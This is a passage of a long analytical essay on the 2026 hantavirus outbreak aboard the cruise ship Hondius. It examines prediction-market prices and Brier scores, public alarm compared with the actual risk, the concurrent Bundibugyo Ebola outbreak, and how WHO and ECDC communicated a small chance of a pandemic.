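The other comparison is with Manifold, where people bet with play money. Manifold's *Hantavirus pandemic in 2026?* copied Polymarket's question, and its creator remarked on the gap between the two prices. The Manifold price quoted in the LessWrong discussion fell from 8% to 4%, while Polymarket's was 10%. The argument above predicts a lower price on Manifold, because nobody gives up real interest by holding play money. But the two sites also attract different people, so this isn't a clean test.

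### Betting on WHO's wording

Critics on LessWrong argued that a market price combines a guess about what will happen with a guess about how the market's rules will apply to it. Most readers care only about the first guess, but traders can make money by being better at the second, so they end up studying WHO's terminology instead of the virus.

Polymarket's pandemic market resolves to "yes" if WHO explicitly describes hantavirus, or a hantavirus outbreak, as a "pandemic" in an official communication by 31 December 2026. Declaring a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) doesn't count by itself. The rules also cover haemorrhagic fever with renal syndrome, a different illness that other hantaviruses cause in Europe and Asia. A careless sentence in a WHO press briefing could in principle have settled the market as "yes" with no pandemic under way.

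The opposite error, a "no" payout while a pandemic was developing, was more likely. If five infected travellers had each started a chain of infection ashore, with every case infecting 2.12 others and no one doing anything to stop it, the total would have reached roughly 17,000 cases by the end of the year. That allows for about ten more rounds of infection at 22 days each. WHO had counted more than 118,000 COVID cases when it first called that outbreak a pandemic in March 2020. The market might well have paid "no" even with a hantavirus pandemic on the way, so a trader who seriously feared one in 2027 had little reason to buy "yes" for 2026. The right price for this question was therefore lower than the chance of an eventual pandemic, which makes 7 cents look even more excessive.

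Manifold's *What will happen related to the Hantavirus in 2026?* was ambiguous. Traders gave a 9% chance of at least 1,000 cases and 7% of at least 5,000, but one commenter asked which hantavirus counted, since Hantaan virus alone causes 9,000 to 12,000 cases a year in China. The 7% was an average over two readings of the question. Reaching 5,000 cases was almost certain if the Chinese cases counted, and far less likely than 7% if only Andes virus from the ship did.

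Some critics suggested betting on the number of deaths, which would measure the harm directly. The platforms have since moved a little in this direction. EconoTimes' *Kalshi and Polymarket Add U.S. Measles Contracts as Health Markets Expand* (2026) reported in November that both had added contracts on US measles counts. Counts have problems too, such as later revisions, but they leave much less room for dispute than the word "pandemic".

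A shorter deadline would help too. If the Polymarket question had closed on 31 July, a trader who put the risk at 1% and wanted a return of 8% a year would have kept buying "no" until "yes" fell to 2.5 cents, rather than stopping at 5.6 cents.

### The case for the markets

The defenders in the LessWrong discussion mostly accepted that 8% was too high but thought it was useful anyway. One said that the number had saved at least an hour of reading, and that the difference between 8% and 40% was huge even to someone who didn't fully trust either figure. Another pointed out that "unlikely" may mean only "less than 50%".

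They also valued being able to watch the price move. Many news outlets have a reason to make every outbreak sound like an emergency, so readers can't easily tell from the tone whether the danger has gone from 5% to 50%, but a price would show the change. If people had started catching the virus on trains in May, anyone who noticed early could have made a lot of money by buying "yes" at 7 cents, and the price would have risen quickly. The forces that hold a price up near 7 cents wouldn't have prevented that rise.

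This is a good argument for using a market as an alarm, but a much weaker defence of the figure itself. One defender said that knowing the chance was somewhere between 1% and 10% was already extremely helpful, and it probably was for a person deciding whether to read more about hantavirus. But a health ministry couldn't use the market price to tell a 7% chance of a pandemic from a one in 10,000 chance. With a virus this deadly, the first would justify emergency spending on a vaccine, whereas the second might justify a research grant.

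Another LessWrong user then offered to bet the main critic 1,000 dollars against the critic's 20,000 that there would be a pandemic. The critic would break even if the chance of a pandemic was 4.8%, and someone who thought it was 0.1% would expect to gain about 980 dollars. The critic refused, objecting to the time it would take to negotiate terms and to the idea that turning down a bet discredits an argument. The refusal seems fair, since 980 dollars is only about a 5% return on 20,000 dollars put at risk for almost eight months. A similarly low return kept traders from buying more "no" on Polymarket.

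### The Brier scores

The *Brier score* is the usual way to mark a probability once the answer is known. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. For *N* questions, the score is the average:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower is better. A perfect forecast scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

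The score rewards honesty. If the true chance is *q* and a forecaster states *p*, the expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The second term doesn't depend on the forecast, and the first is smallest when *p* = *q*. Raising a forecast to look cautious, or lowering it to look bold, therefore makes the expected score worse.

| Forecast | Probability | Score if "no" | Score if "yes" | Closing date |
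|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, five or more cases beyond the ship | 15% | 0.0225 | 0.72 | 31 July, resolved "no" |
| Metaculus, PHEIC | 2% | 0.0004 | 0.96 | 31 December |
| Manifold, PHEIC | 16% | 0.0256 | 0.71 | 31 December |
| Kalshi, PHEIC | 22.9% | 0.0524 | 0.59 | 31 December |
| Polymarket, "pandemic", 18 May | 7% | 0.0049 | 0.86 | 31 December |
| Manifold, "pandemic" | 2% | 0.0004 | 0.96 | 31 December |
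| Wildeford, pandemic | below 1% | below 0.0001 | above 0.98 | None given |

Only the first row is final. There were fewer than five cases among "non-passengers", whether or not the crew are counted. The PHEIC and "pandemic" markets stay open until the end of December 2026. The *Hondius* outbreak is over, so a "yes" would almost certainly require a new outbreak, and the scores in the "no" column are very likely to stand.

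Scores are comparable only between forecasts of the same event made at about the same time, so ranking the whole column would be a mistake. Metaculus scored 0.0225 on one question and will probably score 0.0004 on the other, but that doesn't make the first forecast worse. If the true chance of five cases was 15%, then 15% was the best possible forecast, and its expected score was 0.13. On the PHEIC question, Metaculus did better than Kalshi and Manifold, though it had the small advantage of publishing a few days later.

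The Brier score also barely distinguishes between very low probabilities. If an event doesn't happen, the scores for forecasts of 2% and one in 10,000 differ by only 0.0004. If it does happen, they score 0.96 and almost exactly 1, even though the second forecast gave the event a probability 200 times lower. The logarithmic score is a better choice for pandemics because it penalizes the second forecast much more heavily. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, so if the event happens, the two forecasts score 3.9 and 9.2.

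### How little one outcome proves

Suppose one forecaster said 2% and another said 9%, and the event didn't happen. The first had given that outcome a 98% chance and the second 91%, so the evidence favours the first by a factor of

$$\frac{0.98}{0.91} \approx 1.08$$

Someone who began with no opinion about whether the 2% or the 9% forecaster was better should now be 52% confident that it was the 2% forecaster. Replacing the 9% with Kalshi's 22.9% raises the odds in favor of the 2% forecaster to only 1.27 to 1. Even against Polymarket's implausibly high opening price of 35 cents, the odds are only 1.5 to 1.

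Forty-one outbreaks in a row without a "yes" would favour the 2% forecaster over the 9% forecaster by 20 to 1. A single "yes" would favour the 9% forecaster by 4.5 to 1, cancelling about 20 of those "no" answers. Brier scores don't separate the two any faster. If 2% is right, the 9% forecaster's score is worse by an average of 0.0049 per question, but the difference varies by chance by about 0.02 either way on each question. Telling them apart with reasonable confidence therefore takes about 64 independent questions.

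The *Hondius* outbreak led to dozens of markets, on cases, deaths, a PHEIC, a pandemic and a vaccine. Nearly all of them depended on whether the virus spread ashore, so a forecaster who got ten of them right had mostly made one correct prediction. A fair test needs many separate outbreaks, with the questions and closing dates fixed before anyone knows which outbreaks will fizzle out. It also has to include forgotten forecasts, because after an outbreak ends quietly, people tend to quote those who said it would.

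With enough questions, we can check a forecaster's *calibration*, or whether events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. A forecaster who gives an event a 2% chance in each of 100 separate outbreaks should expect it to happen in about two of them. If it happens in none, 2% was probably a bit high.

A forecast can have visible flaws before the outcome is known. The Kalshi price was suspect in May because it was nearly as high as the historical rate for all diseases combined, and OutbreakWatch's two prices contradicted each other regardless of what the virus did next.

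### Earlier forecasts of H5N1, mpox and other outbreaks

The Biosecurity Forecasting Group (2025), about 20 people with experience in virology, public health or forecasting, published a more useful record that listed each question with its rules, the average forecast and the result.

The group's short-range forecasts from February 2025 gave high probabilities to the correct outcomes, but the questions were easy. With 11 days left in the month and around 70 human cases of H5N1 bird flu already counted in the United States, the group gave 97.7% to the correct range of 70 to 100 cases by month's end. It gave 90.2% to the correct range for infected livestock herds, and 96.8% to there being 11 or more Ebola cases worldwide by 1 May. Uganda had 12 by mid-March.

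Mpox was harder to forecast, and the group gave 37.3% to the correct range and 35% to the one below it. The final count of 126,441 was just above the boundary between them. The published averages for that question add up to 73% instead of 100%, so there was some fault in how the group combined its answers. Another question asked how many US states had reported human cases of H5N1. The answer was 15, which fell in two of the ranges offered, 10–15 and 15–20, so the question had no single correct range.

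The group also made forecasts similar to those needed for the *Hondius* outbreak. It put the probability of at least five American deaths from H5N1 by 1 May 2025 at 7.7%, after two members had started at 63% and 80% and lowered their estimates when no further deaths followed. It lowered its estimate for a new Marburg outbreak of five or more cases by the same date from 17% to 13.9%, because the birthing season of the bats that carry the virus was ending. Neither event happened, so both forecasts scored well, but by the arithmetic above those scores are weak evidence of skill.

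The group's most informative result was a failed forecast of human H5N1 cases in the US. In February 2025, it gave a 6.6% chance that the total on 1 January 2026 would be 70–100, a 42.2% chance of 100–200 and a 33.7% chance of 200–300. The count then barely moved for the rest of the year and stayed in the lowest range. The squared errors over all four ranges add up to 1.17, which is worse than the 0.75 from giving each range 25%. The forecasters had watched cases climb through the winter and expected the rise to continue.

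Metaculus has a similar test under way. Its update that covered the *Hondius* also forecast 3,498 US measles cases for 2026, with a 50% chance of a total between 2,850 and 4,445. For clade I mpox, the more severe form, it forecast 37 US cases, with a 50% chance of 28 to 47 and a 3.4% chance of more than 100. (The update's summary gives 27 instead of 37, which is outside the forecast's 50% range and must be a misprint.) A well-calibrated forecaster's 50% ranges should miss half the time, so these two can't show much about accuracy either, but they are about separate diseases, unlike most of the hantavirus questions.

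## Why public alarm can exceed the risk, and when it does not

In mid-May 2026, about a quarter of the Canadians who had heard of hantavirus worried that it could cause another pandemic, but only 3% had avoided or changed travel plans because of it. Both figures come from Leger's *Public Attitudes Toward Hantavirus* (2026), an online poll of 1,511 adults. They should be considered separately because worry like this does harm mainly through what people do about it.

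Neither figure justifies the word "panic". The sociologist Enrico Quarantelli defined panic in 1954 as acute fear with a loss of self-control, followed by irrational flight that disregards other people. Someone who reads about hantavirus until two in the morning is worried, perhaps too worried, but isn't panicking in this sense.

### What people felt and did

Leger ran its poll from 15 to 18 May, just as a Canadian passenger tested positive, so concern in Canada was probably near its height. Of those who had heard of the virus, 38% were concerned, but only 7% were very concerned. About half had responded in some way, most of them by following the news more closely or looking up the symptoms and how the virus spreads. Even among the concerned, only 5% had avoided or changed travel plans.

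Other surveys found very different levels of concern. KSL's *Poll* reported that six in ten people in Utah were at least somewhat concerned. *Something deeper than hantavirus*, from the newsletter Your Local Epidemiologist, reported that only 20% of respondents to its weekly survey were concerned, while 60% were just curious. The newsletter's readers are not a cross-section of the public, and many of the curious respondents might have chosen "somewhat concerned" if there had been no milder option.

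In the same week, the newsletter's team saw people "spiraling" on social media. Searches containing "pandemic" also rose, according to NPR's *COVID is shaping Americans' reaction to Ebola and hantavirus* (2026). Neither is a good measure of how most people felt, because frightened people post more than uninterested people, and people also search out of curiosity.

*Survey on media coverage and perceptions of risk related to the hantavirus*, by the Science Outreach and Science Education research group, found low concern overall among 836 adults surveyed online in German-speaking countries. Respondents who thought the communication they saw focused on risk were more concerned, and this link was stronger for scientists' communication than for journalism. Scientists may have frightened people, or people who were already frightened may have paid more attention to the alarming parts.

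Rumours were a more likely source of harm. On 6 May, a Texas doctor posted that the antiparasitic drug ivermectin "should work" against hantavirus, and the next day offered to sell it without a prescription to followers in Texas (KFF, *Hantavirus Outbreak Revives COVID-Era False Health Claims*). There is no evidence that it would work. Other posts misread a Pfizer document as proof that COVID vaccines caused hantavirus. The claim that somebody had planned the outbreak was less widespread. KFF does not estimate how many people took ivermectin, so it is unclear how much harm the rumours caused, if any.

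This fits disaster research since the 1950s. Quarantelli and later sociologists interviewed survivors of fires, earthquakes and explosions, and found that mass panic was rare. Most people stayed with their families, and many helped strangers. John Drury, Chris Cocking and Stephen Reicher found the same in survivors' accounts of the 2005 London bombings.

Epidemics are a harder test, because people have weeks to act on their fear and can catch the disease from one another. In 1994, hundreds of thousands of people left the Indian city of Surat within days of an outbreak of pneumonic plague that killed about 50. Leaving wasn't clearly irrational, since pneumonic plague is deadly and passes between people, but it could have spread the disease. Nothing comparable happened in response to the outbreak on the *Hondius*.

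### Why this virus was frightening

In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic reviewed studies in which people rated dozens of hazards on qualities such as how new, controllable and deadly they were. The answers fell into two main groups, dread and unfamiliarity. Dread covers hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal. Unfamiliarity covers hazards that are new or invisible, or whose harm is delayed. Public estimates of risk rose with dread, while experts' estimates followed the expected number of deaths. For example, members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th.

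Andes virus, which is deadly, slow to cause symptoms and little known outside South America, would score high on both dread and unfamiliarity. Amesh Adalja, an infectious disease physician, told NPR that some diseases, such as Ebola, spark dread even though influenza kills far more people in an average year.

Slovic also argued that a small accident can reasonably alarm people if it suggests that experts have misunderstood a hazard. Three deaths on a ship were a signal of this kind, so closer attention was sensible in early May, when little was known. By the middle of the month, the genomes and the lack of cases ashore had removed much of the reason for that attention.

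People judge an event to be more likely when they can easily think of examples. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this in 1973 by reading out lists of names, such as 19 famous women and 20 less famous men. When asked whether a list had more men or women, 80 of 99 participants wrongly chose the sex with the more famous names.

The outbreak on the *Hondius* resembled COVID, the most memorable epidemic of most people's lives, which also involved a quarantined cruise ship. An Instagram creator who had relatives in hospital with COVID told NPR that "COVID scarred all of us". But how easily people recall COVID can't fully explain their alarm. In the Leger poll, 46% of adults under 35 worried about another pandemic, compared with 17% of those aged 55 and over, even though both groups lived through COVID and the older one was in far more danger from it.

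When an outcome is vivid enough, people react about as strongly when it is unlikely as when it is likely. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein named this tendency in *Probability Neglect* (2002), drawing partly on an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee. They asked people what they would pay to avoid a painful electric shock. The median answer was $7 for a 1% chance and $10 for a 99% chance. To avoid losing $20, people would pay $1 at 1% and $18 at 99%, which is close to the expected loss.

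Someone picturing their own lungs failing may therefore respond to a one-in-a-million chance much as they would to one in a hundred. But the polls can't show how often this happened, because pollsters asked people how worried they were, not how likely they thought a pandemic was. A Canadian who put the chance of a pandemic at 1% might sensibly have said they were worried, and their estimate would have been better than the prices on some prediction markets.

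Public alarm can exceed the risk when people confuse how deadly a disease is with how widely it will spread. A disease's fatality ratio measures only the share of people who die after catching it. COVID killed fewer than 1% of the people it infected but more than seven million in all, while hantaviruses of every kind killed 59 people in the Americas in 2025. But a disease with a high fatality ratio won't necessarily stay rare. Smallpox killed about 30% of its patients and still spread around the world.

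In the Leger poll, 33% of respondents thought that people most commonly catch hantavirus from an infected person, including 41% of those who were concerned about the virus and 28% of those who were not. The most common source is actually dust from rodent droppings, but the mistake was understandable when the news was about a ship on which people had infected one another.

Contacts greatly outnumber cases, and people can mistake a rising number of contacts for a growing outbreak. KFF Health News' *CDC* (2026), a roundup of news from 15 May, reported in its headline that the United States had no cases but was monitoring 41 people. It linked to a MedPage Today story about more Americans being monitored than previously known. The larger number was good news if anything, since the danger comes from contacts nobody has found.

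A contact with a fever or a doubtful test result is even easier to mistake for a case. Just after the passengers flew home, PolitiFact (2026) described one "patient" in Atlanta with symptoms and another in Nebraska with a positive test, but neither turned out to have Andes virus. Worldwide, authorities monitored about 50 people for every case.

### A 40% fatality rate for someone never aboard

The chance of dying of a disease is

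$$P(\text{death}) = P(\text{infection}) \times P(\text{death} \mid \text{infection})$$

The news reported the second factor, about 40%. It was roughly the same for everyone, whereas the first varied enormously.

Of the 182 people on the voyage, 7.1% were infected. At a 40% fatality ratio, that gives each person a 2.9% chance of death, or one in 35. Three actually died, or one in 61. Close contacts of patients also had good reason to worry. Health workers in the Los Ríos region of Chile followed 106 such contacts from 2021 to 2025, according to *Differentiated Contact Tracing for Emerging Zoonotic Hantavirus and Ebolavirus Infections*, and six (5.7%) caught the virus, all within households. At 40% fatality, a contact's chance of death would be one in 44.

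For someone with no link to the ship, whether alarm exceeds the risk depends on how far the virus might have spread. The table below uses the probabilities estimated earlier for 8 May, but the numbers of infections are assumptions. The last row is deliberately pessimistic and assumes the virus infects a tenth of the world's 8.3 billion people.

| Cases among people never aboard | Probability | Infections assumed | Expected infections |
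|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 to 4 | 37% | 2 | 0.7 |
| 5 to 99 | 9% | 20 | 1.8 |
| 100 to 1 million | 0.09% | 10,000 | 9 |
| Pandemic | 0.01% | 830 million | 83,000 |

Without the last row, the expected number of infections is about 12, which gives a randomly chosen person a one-in-720-million chance of infection and a one-in-1.8-billion chance of death. Including that row raises the chance of infection to one in 100,000 and the chance of death to one in 250,000, which is about the average American's chance of dying on the roads in any 12 days.

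The 40% fatality ratio mattered much less than it seemed to. If the true ratio was 20%, the risk would be half as large. If the true chance of a pandemic was one in 1,000 instead of one in 10,000, the risk would be ten times higher, about the same as that of four months of road travel. Almost all of the danger to an ordinary person came from a possible pandemic, which hadn't begun and would have taken many months to reach them because each round of Andes virus infection takes about three weeks. They would have had time to change their behaviour once cases started to spread ashore.

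### Ebola in Congo and Uganda

Also in May, officials in the Democratic Republic of the Congo declared a far more harmful outbreak, of Bundibugyo virus, in the province of Ituri. Bundibugyo is a relative of the better-known Zaire strain of Ebola and has no licensed vaccine. WHO declared the outbreak a public health emergency of international concern on 17 May, which it never did for hantavirus.

| Date in 2026 | Confirmed cases in Congo | Deaths | Deaths as share of cases |
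|---|---|---|---|
| 22 June | 1,003 | 254 | 25% |
| 3 July | about 1,460 | about 452 | 31% |
| 15 July | 2,124 | 828 | 39% |
| 30 July | 3,605 | 1,587 | 44% |
| 22 August | 5,514 | 2,642 | 48% |
| 2 December | 12,550 | 6,209 | 49% |

The July figures come from WHO, and the last row comes from its *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). The figures for 3 July were calculated by subtracting later cases. Some of the growth in July reflected wider testing, but most of the later increase was real spread. The *Hondius* outbreak had killed three people when it ended on 2 July. The Congolese outbreak had killed about 150 times as many by then, and about 2,000 times as many by December.

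The fatality ratio was again a poor guide to the risk. In June it was 25% for Bundibugyo, well below the 40% that people were hearing for hantavirus. It then nearly doubled, probably partly because many of the patients counted in June died later.

On 18 May, Wen (2026), in *Why Congo's Ebola outbreak is far more alarming than hantavirus*, complained that the media had been fixated on the ship while the Ebola outbreak, which had already killed more than 100 people, received far less attention. This was a columnist's impression, not a count of news stories, but there is some evidence on attention to Ebola. Öztürk and Aylı (2026), in *Public Information Demand During the 2026 Bundibugyo Virus Outbreak*, measured worldwide Google searches on a scale where the busiest month since 2013 scores 100. That month was October 2014, during the West African epidemic. The 2026 outbreak peaked at 6, although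 their data covered only its first few weeks. An earlier Congolese outbreak, which killed 2,299 people between 2018 and 2020, peaked at 5.

Distance probably explains much of this. The 2014 peak came when Ebola reached the United States. According to Policy Options (2026), Ebola became believable as a global risk on 31 May 2026, when officials in Brazil and Italy disclosed suspected cases. Tests later ruled out both. In late June, with more than 1,000 people in Congo infected, 42% of the 1,321 American adults polled by KFF (2026) still weren't sure whether their government was doing enough to help fight the outbreak in Africa.

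People in Europe and North America had little reason to fear Ebola either. France had one imported case, and none of the five flight contacts there fell ill. Caitlin Rivers, an epidemiologist at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that she was "very concerned about the Ebola outbreak as an epidemiologist" but "not worried as a mom". Parents in Ituri did have good reason to worry.

### When the reassurance was wrong

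Alarm about a new virus can be justified, as it was in early 2020. Throughout February, US health officials described the immediate risk of COVID to the American public as low, and newspapers told readers to worry about flu instead. On 28 February, Sunstein wrote in a Bloomberg column that many people were more frightened of the coronavirus than they had reason to be, and blamed probability neglect. Within a month he was arguing for strict precautions, and by the end of the year COVID had killed about 350,000 Americans. His column should caution anyone who uses the same research to dismiss fear of a new virus, because the research explains why people overreact to small risks but can't establish whether a particular risk is small.

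The number of deaths so far is also a poor guide to an epidemic's risk. In *The News-to-Death Ratio Strikes Again*, Heneghan revived a calculation that Hans Rosling made early in the 2009 swine flu pandemic, when there were 8,176 news stories for every death. Swine flu went on to kill an estimated 150,000 to 575,000 people in its first year. COVID had killed only about 200 people by the end of January 2020. On the blog Trust the Evidence, Heneghan and Tom Jefferson pointed out that hantavirus had killed nobody in the United Kingdom, unlike strokes and lung cancer. But strokes kill roughly the same number of people from one year to the next, whereas an epidemic can grow a thousandfold.

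The risk depends mainly on how fast an outbreak can grow. If each COVID case infected 2.5 others and each round of infection took five days, cases would multiply by about 240 in a month. An official could correctly say that the current risk from COVID was low, yet the statement could be badly misleading by the time people acted on it. If each Andes virus case infected 2.12 others, as happened early in the Epuyén outbreak, and each round took 22 days, cases would less than triple in a month.

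The evidence was different too. By late January 2020, researchers had estimated that COVID's R was between 2 and 3 in ordinary life in Wuhan, and there were already thousands of cases. In May 2026, every known Andes case came from one ship. People who offered reassurance about COVID in 2020 ignored evidence available at the time, while most of the reassurance about hantavirus was consistent with the evidence.

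Some of the reassurance still went too far. In the Orange County Register's *Don't worry about hantavirus! (Wait, should we worry about hantavirus?)* (2026), the demographer Andrew Noymer said, "I am an alarmist. And I am not alarmed." That was fair, but he added that the virus "just doesn't have pandemic potential". Two days later, experts convened by WHO concluded that the virus could sustain spread between people. In August, Tang (2026), in *Misinformation about the recent hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship*, corrected six online myths but also stated flatly that the virus does not spread through the air, a question WHO had left open.

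Commentators who say "don't worry" about every outbreak will usually be right. Rivers told NPR that a major outbreak draws international attention about every two years, and most of these never threaten the average person in a rich country. But these commentators will be wrong about the rare outbreak that does, and that mistake can do more harm than all the needless worry about the others.

### The argument from heavy tails

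Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb put that asymmetry into numbers in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020). They collected 72 epidemics from the past 2,500 years that had each killed at least 1,000 people, and studied how often the death toll exceeded various sizes. For large epidemics, the pattern was close to

$$P(\text{deaths} > x) \approx C\,x^{-\alpha}$$

where C is a constant and α measures how quickly larger epidemics become rarer. They estimated that α is below 1. With α = 0.6, near their estimate, epidemics ten times as deadly are about a quarter as common, because 10⁻⁰·⁶ ≈ 0.25. Each tenfold step up in size therefore adds about 2.5 times as many expected deaths as the step before, and the largest epidemics account for most of the total. (If the formula held without limit, the average would be infinite. Cirillo and Taleb capped it at the population of the world.)

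If deaths follow this pattern, the average of past outbreaks is a very poor guide, because it depends mostly on whether the record happens to include one of the largest. A long run of small outbreaks would not be much comfort either. Taleb had used similar reasoning in January 2020, when he, Joseph Norman and Yaneer Bar-Yam called for early restrictions on travel and contact to stop COVID. They were right, and many calmer commentators were wrong. Mpox later caused a global epidemic despite its long record of short transmission chains.

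The argument has an important gap when applied to the *Hondius*, because every epidemic in Cirillo and Taleb's data had killed at least 1,000 people and this one had killed three. Most animal viruses that infect a few people never come near that threshold, so a forecaster has to weight the heavy-tailed risk by the probability of reaching it. For Andes virus, almost all of that probability comes from the possibility that the usual account of how it spreads is wrong.

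The table of expected infections already includes that possibility. The outcome in its last row has a one-in-10,000 chance but accounts for more than 99.9% of the expected infections, which fits Cirillo and Taleb's emphasis on rare, extreme events. This is a good reason to spend money on preventing a pandemic, but it doesn't make a pandemic more likely.

### Whether quarantine kept the outbreak small

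Another objection is that the outbreak may have looked harmless only because authorities took it so seriously. On 15 May, Tedros called the response "a recent, prime example" of what international cooperation can achieve (WHO, 2026). He was praising work his own organization had coordinated, but he could still have been right.

Five patients fell ill from 8 May onwards. If they had gone home as ordinary travellers, they would have infected fewer than one other person between them at the household R of 0.13, or about 11 at the early Epuyén R of 2.12. The lower figure is more plausible for sick people at home, and the patients who were ill ashore before the diagnosis infected nobody, even without quarantine. Quarantine may therefore have prevented a few infections or none. It also guarded against the higher figure, and nobody could have known in May that this protection would turn out to be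 unnecessary.

Bundibugyo offers a clearer comparison, because Uganda and Congo responded differently to the same virus. Uganda had 15 imported cases, which led to only five more among contacts and health workers, and tracers listed 831 contacts. ESCMID's *Day-100 update Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (2026) reports that WHO and Africa CDC confirmed the end of the Ugandan outbreak on 27 August. In Congo, tracers were still reaching only 79 to 84% of contacts each week in the autumn, short of the 95% target, and the virus was spreading in 44 health zones in early December. The response very likely mattered, but contact tracing can't explain the whole difference, because Congo also had armed conflict, displaced people and a much larger outbreak to begin with.

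### Strong action without personal fear

If quarantine helped, the lack of spread doesn't prove that officials overreacted. But quarantine's success wouldn't mean that people with no link to the ship, such as a schoolteacher in Ohio, should have been afraid. Officials can lower the chance of a pandemic for everyone, whereas those people could do almost nothing about it in May.

The difference shows up in a rough calculation. At 40% fatality, the 83,000 expected infections would lead to about 33,000 expected deaths. Keeping all 317 high-risk contacts in quarantine for 42 days takes about 13,300 person-days. If that halved the chance of a pandemic, it would save more than one expected life per person-day. Even if the estimate of expected deaths is a hundred times too high, quarantine would save one expected life per 80 person-days, which would still make it well worth doing. The calculation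 leaves out the money spent and the distress of the people confined, but neither is likely to change that conclusion.

Public fear can be useful when it makes governments pay attention, but it is unreliable because a frightening story close to home attracts more attention than a larger disaster far away. Craig Spencer, an emergency physician at Brown University, told NPR that American cuts to staff and foreign aid were affecting the response in Congo. The State Department denied that the aid cuts had affected it. Any budget change prompted by public concern in May 2026 could have done more good in Congo than on the *Hondius*.

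Fear can also protect people directly once a virus is spreading around them. Using mobile phone data, Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson found that visits to American businesses fell by about 60 percentage points in the spring of 2020, and that legal restrictions explained only seven of those points. Most people stayed away by choice, which reduced their chance of catching COVID in a city where it was spreading. A Canadian who stopped going to shops over hantavirus in May 2026 would not have reduced their risk, because nobody in those shops had the virus.

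## Telling the public about a small chance of a large epidemic

In May 2026, most of the officials who had to describe the risk from the *Hondius* outbreak used the word "low". The outbreak was very dangerous for the people from the ship and posed no immediate danger to almost anyone else, but it had a tiny chance of becoming a worldwide disaster.

### What officials and experts said

At a briefing on 7 May, WHO (2026) rated the public health risk as low and warned that more cases were possible. From 8 May it rated the risk to passengers and crew separately, as moderate. ECDC's *Hantavirus-associated cluster of illness on a cruise ship* (2026) had already rated the risk to the general population of the EU as "very low", the agency's lowest category.

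Some people went further. Maria Van Kerkhove of WHO said "This is not the start of a COVID pandemic" (UN Geneva, *Hantavirus outbreak on cruise ship not ‘another COVID’, WHO says*, 2026). Jorge Salinas, a Stanford physician, said that hantavirus could not cause a global pandemic (Williams, *Five things to know about hantavirus from a Stanford Medicine expert*, 2026). Vinay Prasad, a former official at the US Food and Drug Administration, wrote that there was "no chance this will become a pandemic". *The hantavirus test case* (gooznews) quotes him alongside several more cautious experts.

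Joseph Allen, a professor of public health at Harvard, thought an Andes virus pandemic unlikely but called any certainty "hubris". Luis Escobar, a disease ecologist at Virginia Tech, answered "yes" when asked whether the virus had pandemic potential. His reasons included its spread between people, its long incubation period and the lack of a vaccine.

These experts disagreed less than they seemed to. Escobar was talking about what the virus could do, and he added that local epidemiologists with enough resources had contained earlier outbreaks. Someone who put the chance of a pandemic at one in 10,000 could agree with him, with Allen and with Van Kerkhove, but not with "no chance" or "unable". But a reader who read "pandemic potential" from one expert and "no chance" from another could not tell how far apart they were, because neither gave a number.

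### How an official "low" comes about

WHO's standard method builds on a manual from 2012, according to WHO's *Rapid risk assessment*. In the *Risk Assessment Manual*, a team of experts picks one of five words for how likely an event is and one of five for how bad its consequences would be. A grid then turns each pair into an overall risk: low, moderate, high or very high. The manual suggests these probabilities for the first set of words:

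| Likelihood | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95% or more |
| Highly likely | 70–94% |
| Likely | 30–69% |
| Unlikely | 5–29% |
| Very unlikely | Below 5% |

The bottom category is far too wide for pandemics. A 4% chance and a one-in-10,000 chance are both "very unlikely", though the first is 400 times higher. The overall rating is even less informative, since a reader can't tell whether "low" describes a likely nuisance or an unlikely catastrophe. It is also often unclear whether the rating refers to one infection ashore, a local cluster or a pandemic.

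The ratings make more sense as instructions to officials. In the manual, a low risk calls for routine procedures and a moderate risk calls for specific monitoring or control measures. People from the ship needed quarantine and the rest of the world needed nothing special, so "moderate" and "low" were reasonable ratings. But most people who hear that a risk is low want to know whether they will be all right, not which procedures a ministry should follow.

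ECDC's *Operational tool on rapid risk assessment methodology* (2019) sets out seven yes-or-no questions. Four determine the probability: whether the disease has a route into Europe, whether people there are likely to encounter it, whether they are highly susceptible, and whether it is likely to spread. The other three determine the impact: whether severe disease is likely, whether a significant number of people will be affected, and whether effective treatments and controls exist. If the assessment team doesn't know an answer, it assumes the one that leads to a higher risk. The team answers the questions separately for each group whose risk may differ.

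A yes-or-no answer conveys the most likely outcome well but leaves out the rare one. If a pandemic has a one-in-10,000 chance, the sensible answer to "will a significant number of people be affected?" is no. Yet the possibility of a pandemic accounted for almost all of the expected infections among people with no link to the ship.

Under both methods, teams should also assess their level of confidence, and the WHO manual says they should include it in their conclusions. WHO gave reasons for its ratings on 27 May but no confidence level. "Low, with moderate confidence" would have been slightly better, though it still contains no number.

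The manual defends its use of words by warning that a numerical assessment based on poor data can be less scientific than a careful verbal one. This is a good argument against publishing a figure such as 0.013%, but not against saying "well under 1%", which most experts would probably have accepted in May.

### Sandman's advice

Peter Sandman, a retired Rutgers professor and one of the founders of risk communication, emailed his advice to a CNN reporter on 7 and 10 May. *Hantavirus Uncertainty in the Wake of COVID* (Sandman, 2026) includes excerpts from both emails.

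Sandman thought officials should begin by agreeing that the outbreak felt like COVID. People were dying of a virus that most of the public had never heard of, experts were saying there was nothing to worry about, and no port wanted the ship. He thought officials should mention these similarities and grant that some scepticism about official reassurance is wise. In his view, they would have earned the right to explain why this outbreak was different only after doing so.

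At a CDC briefing on 13 May, a reporter asked what the agency would say to people who remembered that early reports about COVID had also described the risk as low. David Fitter, who was leading the agency's hantavirus response, replied that this was a known virus and that CDC knew how to respond to it (CDC, 2026). That difference from COVID was worth explaining, but the question was about trust, and Fitter did not acknowledge that the early reassurance about COVID had been wrong.

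Sandman also wanted officials to add a "verbal asterisk" to every reassuring message. He wanted them to admit that they know less about hantaviruses than they would like, that a surprising mutation is possible but unlikely, and that they don't know how often a superspreader might infect people through casual contact.

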